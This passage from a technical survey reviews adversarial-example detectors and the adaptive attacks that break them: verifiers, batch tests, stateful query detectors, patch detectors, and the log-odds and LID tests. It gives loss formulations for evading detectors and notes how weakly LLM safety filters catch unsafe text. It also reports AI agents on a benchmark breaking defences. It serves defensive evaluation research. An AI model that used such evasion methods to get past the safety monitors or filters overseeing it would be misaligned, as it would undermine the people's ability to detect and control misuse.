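The November 2026 verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far has less impressive but more believable results. It starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to give adversarial images their true labels, so it is in effect an adversarially trained classifier used as a detector. The detection score rises as the verifier's confidence in the classifier's label falls. Because the verifier is used only for detection, the system can keep the original classifier's labels, which were right for 93.4% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 85.7% for the verifier's.

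For each training image with true label y, the defender picks a wrong label r and searches within 8/255 for an image u that minimises

L(f(u), r) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

where f is now the classifier and g the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from y. The third, G, is low when the activations resemble those of clean images in class r. It uses a "signature" for each class, a set of up to 256 activations that best separate its genuine members from adversarial images aimed at it. The signatures play no part once training is over.

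Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier against three attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, including two that were not used in its training. Between 51% and 57.5% of the successful attacks got past the verifier, at a false positive rate of about 5%. Four simpler detectors, each tested against an attack on its own score, let through at least 97%. When the designers removed the adaptive attacks from training, the share getting past the verifier on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Training on adaptive attacks therefore helps, but the verifier is still a weak defence because it misses about half of them.

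The signatures seem to have made detection worse. Without them, the verifier's AUC against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 was 83.2% instead of 79.1%, and fewer attacks got through. The signatures mainly improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

About 95% of L2 attacks got past the verifier on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. The L2 budget of 3 goes well beyond the training attacks on the small CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, and a change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an L2 size of about 5.2, which is above that budget.

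The tests did not include orthogonal gradient descent, which was designed to improve on attacks that add their terms with fixed weights, as the training attack does. A stronger search might therefore get more than 57.5% of attacks through.

### Judging a batch of images

*USAD* compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using activations from just before the classifier's output. It combines two measurements, both based on the idea that adversarial images behave less predictably than clean ones.

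The first, variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the two sets are:

VD = (V(X) − V(Y))², with V(Z) = 1 − average similarity between pairs of images in Z

where X is the reference set and Y the batch. Similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), adds random noise to each image many times and records how its activations vary together. It then tests whether these patterns of variation differ between the two sets. USAD combines the two measurements with weights that account for how they vary and overlap on clean data.

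To set the threshold, the defender pools the images from both sets, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the score. The test rejects the batch if the real score exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones. It therefore rejects at most 5% of clean batches, provided they come from the same distribution as the reference set.

In the adaptive evaluation, the attacker knew the classifier and the test, and tried to fool the classifier while lowering the test's score. The images came from CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget was 4/255. The table shows how often each test rejected a batch.

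| Test | Unaware attacker, 10 images | Adaptive attacker, 10 images | Adaptive attacker, 20 images | Adaptive attacker, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

These are strong results for such small batches. Against the unaware attacker, Gao and colleagues' earlier batch test rejected only 29.2% of ten-image batches. The attacker could suppress either measurement alone much more easily than the two together. That may be because hiding one exposes the other, or because the combined score is harder for the search to optimise. The attacker was also limited to half the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and a larger budget would allow larger changes to each image.

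Judging images in batches assumes that adversarial images arrive close together. The test rejected every batch of ten adversarial images, but only 35% of batches that mixed ten with 40 clean images, even though the attacker was unaware of the test. VD alone did better on the mixed batches, rejecting 77.8%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, only about 0.5% of 50-image batches contain one, and nearly all of those contain just one. At a 5% false positive rate, even a test that caught every such batch would raise about ten false alarms for each one it caught.

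The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that a clean batch resembles a random draw from the reference set. Fifty frames from one camera may violate this assumption, as may ordinary photographs taken in unusual weather. *USAD* acknowledges that such harmless shifts can trigger the test and that the reference set has to represent the images the system will receive.

They present USAD as a monitor that prompts closer inspection, not as a replacement for detectors that judge single images. They suggest ranking the images in a rejected batch by how much each contributes to the score, but the guarantee doesn't cover that ranking. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to the batch test because his construction requires a separate verdict on each image.

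### Watching for repeated queries

An attacker without the classifier's parameters can still mount a query attack, submitting many slightly different versions of an image and using each output to choose the next version. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report that against an undefended classifier, the HopSkipJump query attack needs about 20,000 to 24,000 queries and the Boundary Attack needs about 30,000 to 35,000. A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries and checks for signs of a query attack.

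Blacklight, by Huiying Li and colleagues, is the best-known example. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short strips and computes a hash, or fingerprint, for each strip. Rounding removes many small changes, so near-copies of an image share fingerprints. Blacklight flags a query if enough of its fingerprints match those of an earlier one. It compares queries from all users, so opening several accounts doesn't help the attacker.

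Outside tests have exposed two weaknesses. The first is that harmless images can also be very similar to one another. Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary images and stills from fixed cameras. With its default settings, Blacklight caught 97% of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, but wrongly flagged 31% and 42% of the harmless images. Most of these false alarms were camera stills, so the false-alarm rates depend heavily on how many stills the testers included. Adjusting the settings removed the false alarms but cut detection to 67% and 54%.

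The second weakness is vulnerability to adaptive attacks. OARS, by Ryan Feng and colleagues, first probes the detector to find how much random noise makes two queries look unrelated. It then uses noise of that size in an ordinary query attack. When Lee and colleagues ran OARS against Blacklight on 20 ImageNet images, it succeeded on 35% with HopSkipJump and 55% with the Boundary Attack. It succeeded on none of 20 CIFAR-10 images. Lee and colleagues were proposing a replacement, so they were not neutral testers.

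Their own detector has two phases. The first resembles Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, with some randomness in the rounding, and groups similar queries into sequences. The second tracks the probability that the classifier assigns, across each sequence, to the label it gave the first query. This probability tends to drift during an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but should vary without a pattern in harmless sequences. The Ljung-Box test, a standard statistical test, is used on sequences of at least 15 queries to check whether the probabilities depend on earlier ones.

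In the mixed test, the new detector's average detection rate for attack queries was 100%, with false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. In a separate test on each dataset, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, 100 of which were made of successive camera stills. A scene that changes gradually, such as a street at dusk, might still produce a drift like an attack's.

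OARS never succeeded against the new detector within 50,000 queries, but this result has several limits:

- The test used 20 images per dataset. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.
- The random rounding misled the probing stage, which settled on less noise than the attack needed. An attacker who knew about the randomness could repeat the probes or add more noise.
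- Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the first phase. The system raises an alarm only if both phases do, so an attacker needs to evade just one of them, and the second had no adaptive test of its own.

The paper reports a 0% success rate for OARS in its results, but its discussion describes OARS as succeeding only with so much noise that the attack loses its purpose.

Even a perfect stateful detector would catch only attackers who have to query the model repeatedly. Someone who has the model's parameters can prepare the adversarial image in private and submit it once. So can someone who builds the image on a substitute model and relies on transfer, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet. Neither attacker produces a series of similar queries for the detector to find.

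### Looking for patches

An adversarial patch, such as a sticker, gives a detector a visible, concentrated disturbance to look for. Many patch detectors mark the parts of the image where some quantity, such as activation strength, exceeds a fixed threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can try to design a patch that keeps the quantity below it.

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, use many thresholds instead of one. SpaNN adds up the activations of the classifier's first convolutional layer at each position, then marks the positions above 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the maximum. At each of the 20 thresholds, it groups neighbouring marked positions into clusters and records four numbers:

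- how many positions it marked
- how many clusters they form
- the average distance between points in the same cluster
- how much that distance varies between clusters

A small neural network then judges how these numbers change as the threshold rises.

The designers trained SpaNN on images with a single patch and tested it on up to four. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, measured over both clean images and attacks that fooled the classifier. Themis, Jedi and NAPGuard are earlier patch detectors.

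| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Themis assumes at most one patch per image, and its accuracy falls sharply when there are more. SpaNN was less accurate at protecting systems that locate people and objects in photographs, where its accuracy ranged from 86% to 95% depending on the dataset and the number of patches.

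The adaptive test covered only one such system, with a single patch on each person. The attacker minimised

(1 − γ) · (loss for hiding the person) + γ · (SpaNN's score)

and tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95, training five patches for each. As γ rose, the patches became worse at hiding people, and this effect was stronger than the fall in SpaNN's detection rate. Byrd Victorica and colleagues conclude that SpaNN is robust to the adaptive attacker.

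The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. They plot the share of images on which the patch worked without a detector and the share on which SpaNN caught the patch, but not how often a patch both worked and escaped detection on the same image, which is what an attacker needs. A fixed γ also makes the attack prone to wasting perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described. SpaNN's marking and clustering steps have no usable gradient, so the strength of an attack also depends on how well it approximates them.

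The attacker's task was also fairly hard, because one patch had to work on every image. In the image classification tests, each patch was made for a particular image, which gives the attacker more freedom, but none of those attacks was adapted to SpaNN.

The same experiment also tested the older detectors independently of their designers. The patches made to evade SpaNN reduced the detection rates of Themis and Jedi to well below what their designers had reported against informed attackers. NAPGuard's detection rate held up at most values of γ but dropped sharply at 0.95. An attack aimed directly at any of these detectors would presumably lower its detection rate further.

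### Filters for language models

Some filters for language models work much like NIC, learning what a network's activations look like on safe data and flagging activations that differ. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested two such filters on six language models. At a 5% false positive rate, the filters caught between 26% and 72% of unsafe cases, depending on the filter and the model. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%. The filters also wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text of a kind missing from their training data. Adjusting them with a small labelled sample reduced that rate to 4.1% or less. The detection rates come from existing collections of harmful requests, toxic language and attacks on language models, so they are little evidence of how the filters would fare against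 an attacker who targets them.

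## What the failed evaluations had in common

When an attack on a detector fails, either no adversarial example within the perturbation budget gets past the detector, or one exists and the search missed it. The two cases look the same in a table of results. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare evaluating a defence to proving that something is impossible. The evaluation has to rule out every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and such arguments are easy to get wrong.

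Lack of effort doesn't explain most of the errors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still defeated all thirteen defences they examined.

### Six common mistakes

- The test ignored the detector. The designers of ML-LOO, which looks for unusual patterns in how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction, attacked only the classifier and reported 99% robust accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked both together and cut it to below 12%.
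- The attack relied on transfer from an undefended model. Images made against the classifier alone rarely got past MagNet, but images made on copies of the whole defence nearly always did.
- The joint loss balanced its terms badly. Even Carlini and Wagner made this mistake in their first attack on the dropout detector, which looked fairly robust until they changed the loss.
- The defence blocked the gradients. The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, and tiny changes to the image alter which outputs those are. The gradient is therefore useless beyond a very short distance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%.
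- The search stopped too early. One evaluation used 20 gradient steps and also let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed those settings and used 75 steps, which reduced accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.
- The budget made the claim implausible. The designers of one MNIST classifier tested it with changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. A sound attack should defeat almost any classifier at that budget, but theirs never brought accuracy down to zero.

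Several of these mistakes often occur together. The k-Winners-Take-All designers also used only 20 to 40 attack steps and relied on transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the model, which they considered the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claim of, say, 40% robust accuracy, even if the true figure is zero.

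### Thirteen defences that already had adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate different ideas. Several were detectors or included a detection step. The paper covers every defence they originally selected, so the attacks' perfect record doesn't come from leaving out failures. They offered their code or adversarial examples to all the designers. One team never replied, and the others all agreed that the attacks worked.

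The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the designers' own. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. DLA's designers similarly reused Carlini and Wagner's code. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers encouraged this habit by presenting only the final, successful attack, so their paper also describes the ideas that failed.

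They recommend attacking the whole defence as a single function where possible. If a defence has many parts, an attacker should look for the one or two that matter, since adding a loss term for each part makes the attack harder to optimise.

They also found that some loss functions were inconsistent, meaning that a lower loss didn't necessarily make a better attack. More steps or better gradients can't fix this, because even a perfect search for the lowest loss could return an image that the defence handles correctly. The adaptive test of NIC may have had this problem, because it tried to change an image's label while keeping the activations that produced the original label.

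The cycle has continued since 2020. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text. Adversarial training has held up under adaptive attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images and gives poor protection against kinds of image changes that weren't used in training.

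### The log-odds test

One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's logits change. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, reasoned that an adversarial change fits one exact picture, so noise should partly undo it and move the logits back towards the true class. If the classifier labels image x as y, the detector computes a score for every other class i:

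scoreᵢ(x) = [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)] − average over noise δ of [z_y(x + δ) − zᵢ(x + δ)]

Here z stands for the logits, so the score is how much y's lead over i shrinks when noise is added. The detector adjusts each score for how much the lead usually shrinks on clean images, and rejects the image if any score exceeds its threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the detector from Roth and colleagues caught 99% of projected gradient descent examples with changes of up to 8/255, at a false positive rate below 1%. They also tested attacks designed to evade it and concluded that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

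Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ordinary attacks fail for two different reasons. The invented numbers below are the wrong label's lead over the true one or, for the clean image, the correct label's lead over the second-highest label.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
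| Logit matching | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Projected gradient descent raises the loss as far as it can, giving the wrong class an abnormally large lead that noise reduces. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just inside the wrong class, so noise easily pushes the image back out. Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack made projected gradient descent more resistant to noise, but it was still designed to maximize the lead.

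An attacker therefore needs an image with an ordinary lead and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image x_t from another class and searched within the budget for an x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This logit-matching attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. Using more types of noise probably lowered detection because each test then needs a looser threshold to keep the total number of false alarms constant. When the attack also averaged its loss over the noise, detection fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues had claimed a 71.4% detection rate for this classifier, presumably against their own adaptive attack. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) independently presented a very similar attack.

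In a later survey, Tramèr found only two detectors whose claims did not imply an implausibly robust classifier. One was Roth and colleagues' detector, though a claim can pass this check and still be false. Their log-odds test might do better with an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to match to those of another image, but Tramèr and colleagues leave that for readers to test.

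### Local intrinsic dimensionality and blocked gradients

The LID detector, a common baseline in later comparisons, measures how an image's activations sit among those of its neighbours. The usual estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of about 1.4, and neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. The second value, the more suspicious one, is higher because in a space with many dimensions, most of the volume around a point lies far from it, so its neighbours tend to be at similar distances.

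In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at one conference, including LID, which its designers had not presented as a complete defence. Against LID, changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) per pixel value reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5%.

Athalye and colleagues counted LID among seven of the nine that relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that give the attacker no useful direction. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes and suggest a remedy for each:

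- Operations such as rounding have no usable gradient, so the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Yu and colleagues later did against feature squeezing.
- Random defences give a different gradient each time, so the attacker averages over many runs.
- Very long computations can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid computing gradients through all those steps.

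### Warning signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that suggest blocked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's parameters does better than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on the changes doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
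- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs apply to detectors too. The third appeared in the DLA designers' adaptive test on CIFAR-10, and the fifth in RADAR's evaluation.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but researchers began using it as a checklist to show that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a randomised defence that has none of the five signs but fails when the attacker averages gradients over its randomness. Carlini and colleagues likewise describe the checklist in their 2019 guide as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that following it blindly will probably do harm.

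Plotting the attack's loss after each step often reveals more than the final success rate. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps against the k-Winners-Take-All network, the loss fluctuated without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. This suggested that individual gradients were misleading, so the researchers averaged them. A loss that levels off, as it did in RADAR's tests, is harder to interpret.

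*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) automates some of these checks. It separates problems with the loss from mistakes in how the attack searches. One such mistake is returning the last image in the search when that image fails but an earlier one succeeded. The paper found this mistake in the projected gradient descent code of the four most widely used attack libraries. It could matter even more when there is a detector, since a step that helps fool the classifier can undo progress on evading the detector, and vice versa.

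### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks look for signs that something went wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues instead test an attack on a problem that they know has a solution. For each clean image, the test works as follows:

1. Make 999 randomly altered versions inside the budget and one at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last. Train a new last layer to give the edge image one label, and the clean image and the other 999 versions another.
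3. Run the designers' original attack on this modified network, starting from the clean image. It should find an image with the edge image's label, because at least one exists within the budget.
4. Try a similar number of random changes. If the designers' attack does little or no better than these, it is probably weak. If the random changes succeed often, the test is too easy to say much about the attack.

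If the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly, the evaluator skips that image. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the remaining images.

Detectors need two versions of the test. The regular version plants an image that the detector accepts. However, the detector was built for a different classification problem and may reject almost nothing here, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version reverses the detector's verdict and plants an image that the detector rejects, so the attack has to find an image that both changes the label and triggers the detector. An attack that passes both versions must be responding to the detector.

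Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. These included the evaluations of all three detectors in the study (the log-odds test, the honeypot detector and ML-LOO). The original ML-LOO attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues' replacement attack, which imitates the activations of an ordinary image, scored 99%. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot detector also fell short of 95%, even though it had defeated the detector, so a stronger attack may exist.

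Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had set it to move images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this error because its modified classifier labels every clean image correctly. In the other, the planted problem was so easy that random changes solved it more than 75% of the time.

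Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, but failing it is a good reason to distrust the evaluation. The test is useful to reviewers because they can apply it without inventing a stronger attack. It also doesn't depend on the detector's design, so it could help settle how reliable the adaptive evaluation of NIC is.

### Can AI agents run the evaluations?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Two of them later helped create AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark in which language-model agents broke a version of MagNet. It contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a standard limit on the size of the changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting a defence as broken if its accuracy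 falls below half its original level.

The table gives the share of defences broken in 2025. The first two rows come from the March preprint and the last two from Carlini and colleagues' July conference version.

| Agent | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

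Most failures on research code came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and computed gradients for 22. A single-step attack then worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The agent never found a way around a defence's misleading gradients.

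People face similar engineering problems. Carlini and colleagues say that re-implementing the nine defences in the 2018 study took five times as long as evaluating their security. Agents that handle old, messy code well would therefore save evaluators a lot of time, even if they invented no new attacks.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published newer scores on this benchmark, but the 37% is almost certainly out of date because AI systems have become much better at programming since July 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help also invented algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models.

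Anyone can verify an agent's successful attack by running the defence on the altered images, but an agent's failed attack is no better evidence of robustness than a person's. Evaluators could require agents to pass Zimmermann and colleagues' test before treating the agents' failures as evidence.

### When a weaker attacker is the real threat

Most of these attacks assume perfect knowledge of the classifier and the detector, but many real attackers know less. A company may run both on its own servers, or combine a public classifier with a private detector. Someone using a standard attack tool may not know that a detector exists. Designing for such attackers is reasonable if the designer says so and the hidden details are likely to stay secret.

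Detectors can work very well against attackers who don't know about them. The log-odds test had a 99% detection rate against such an attacker, even though the attacker knew all the classifier's parameters. But these results depend heavily on which standard attack the attacker uses. Sharma and Chen got past feature squeezing, and Lu and colleagues got past MagNet, with attacks that took no account of the detector.

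Attackers without access to the classifier or the detector must transfer adversarial images from a substitute model or send queries. SFAD did best against both kinds of attack in Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, but it still missed about a third of substitute attacks at a false positive rate of about 11%. If half of all transferred images fool the classifier and the detector misses a third of those, about 17% of attempts succeed, and an attacker with four independent attempts has a better than even chance of at least one success. The detector is much more useful if the operator blocks accounts that trigger it.

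There is less evidence about attackers who learn about a detector by querying it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studied the log-odds test partly because its authors knew of no earlier work on how that detector fared against attackers without access to its internals. An attacker doesn't need to know what kind of test a detector uses if the system's answers show which images it accepts.

Keeping a detector's details secret helps only if an attacker can't build a good enough copy. MagNet failed against attackers who had never seen its trained autoencoders. If attackers do learn the details, a detector may become useless. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on CIFAR-10, a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence had an AUC of 2.7% against an attack on its own score, so adversarial images nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones.

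An AI agent that can read a defence's code and write an adaptive attack makes the perfect-knowledge attacker more realistic wherever that code is public. Designers sometimes assume that attackers won't study a defence because doing so takes skill and time, but this was more plausible when only a few specialists could write adaptive attacks.
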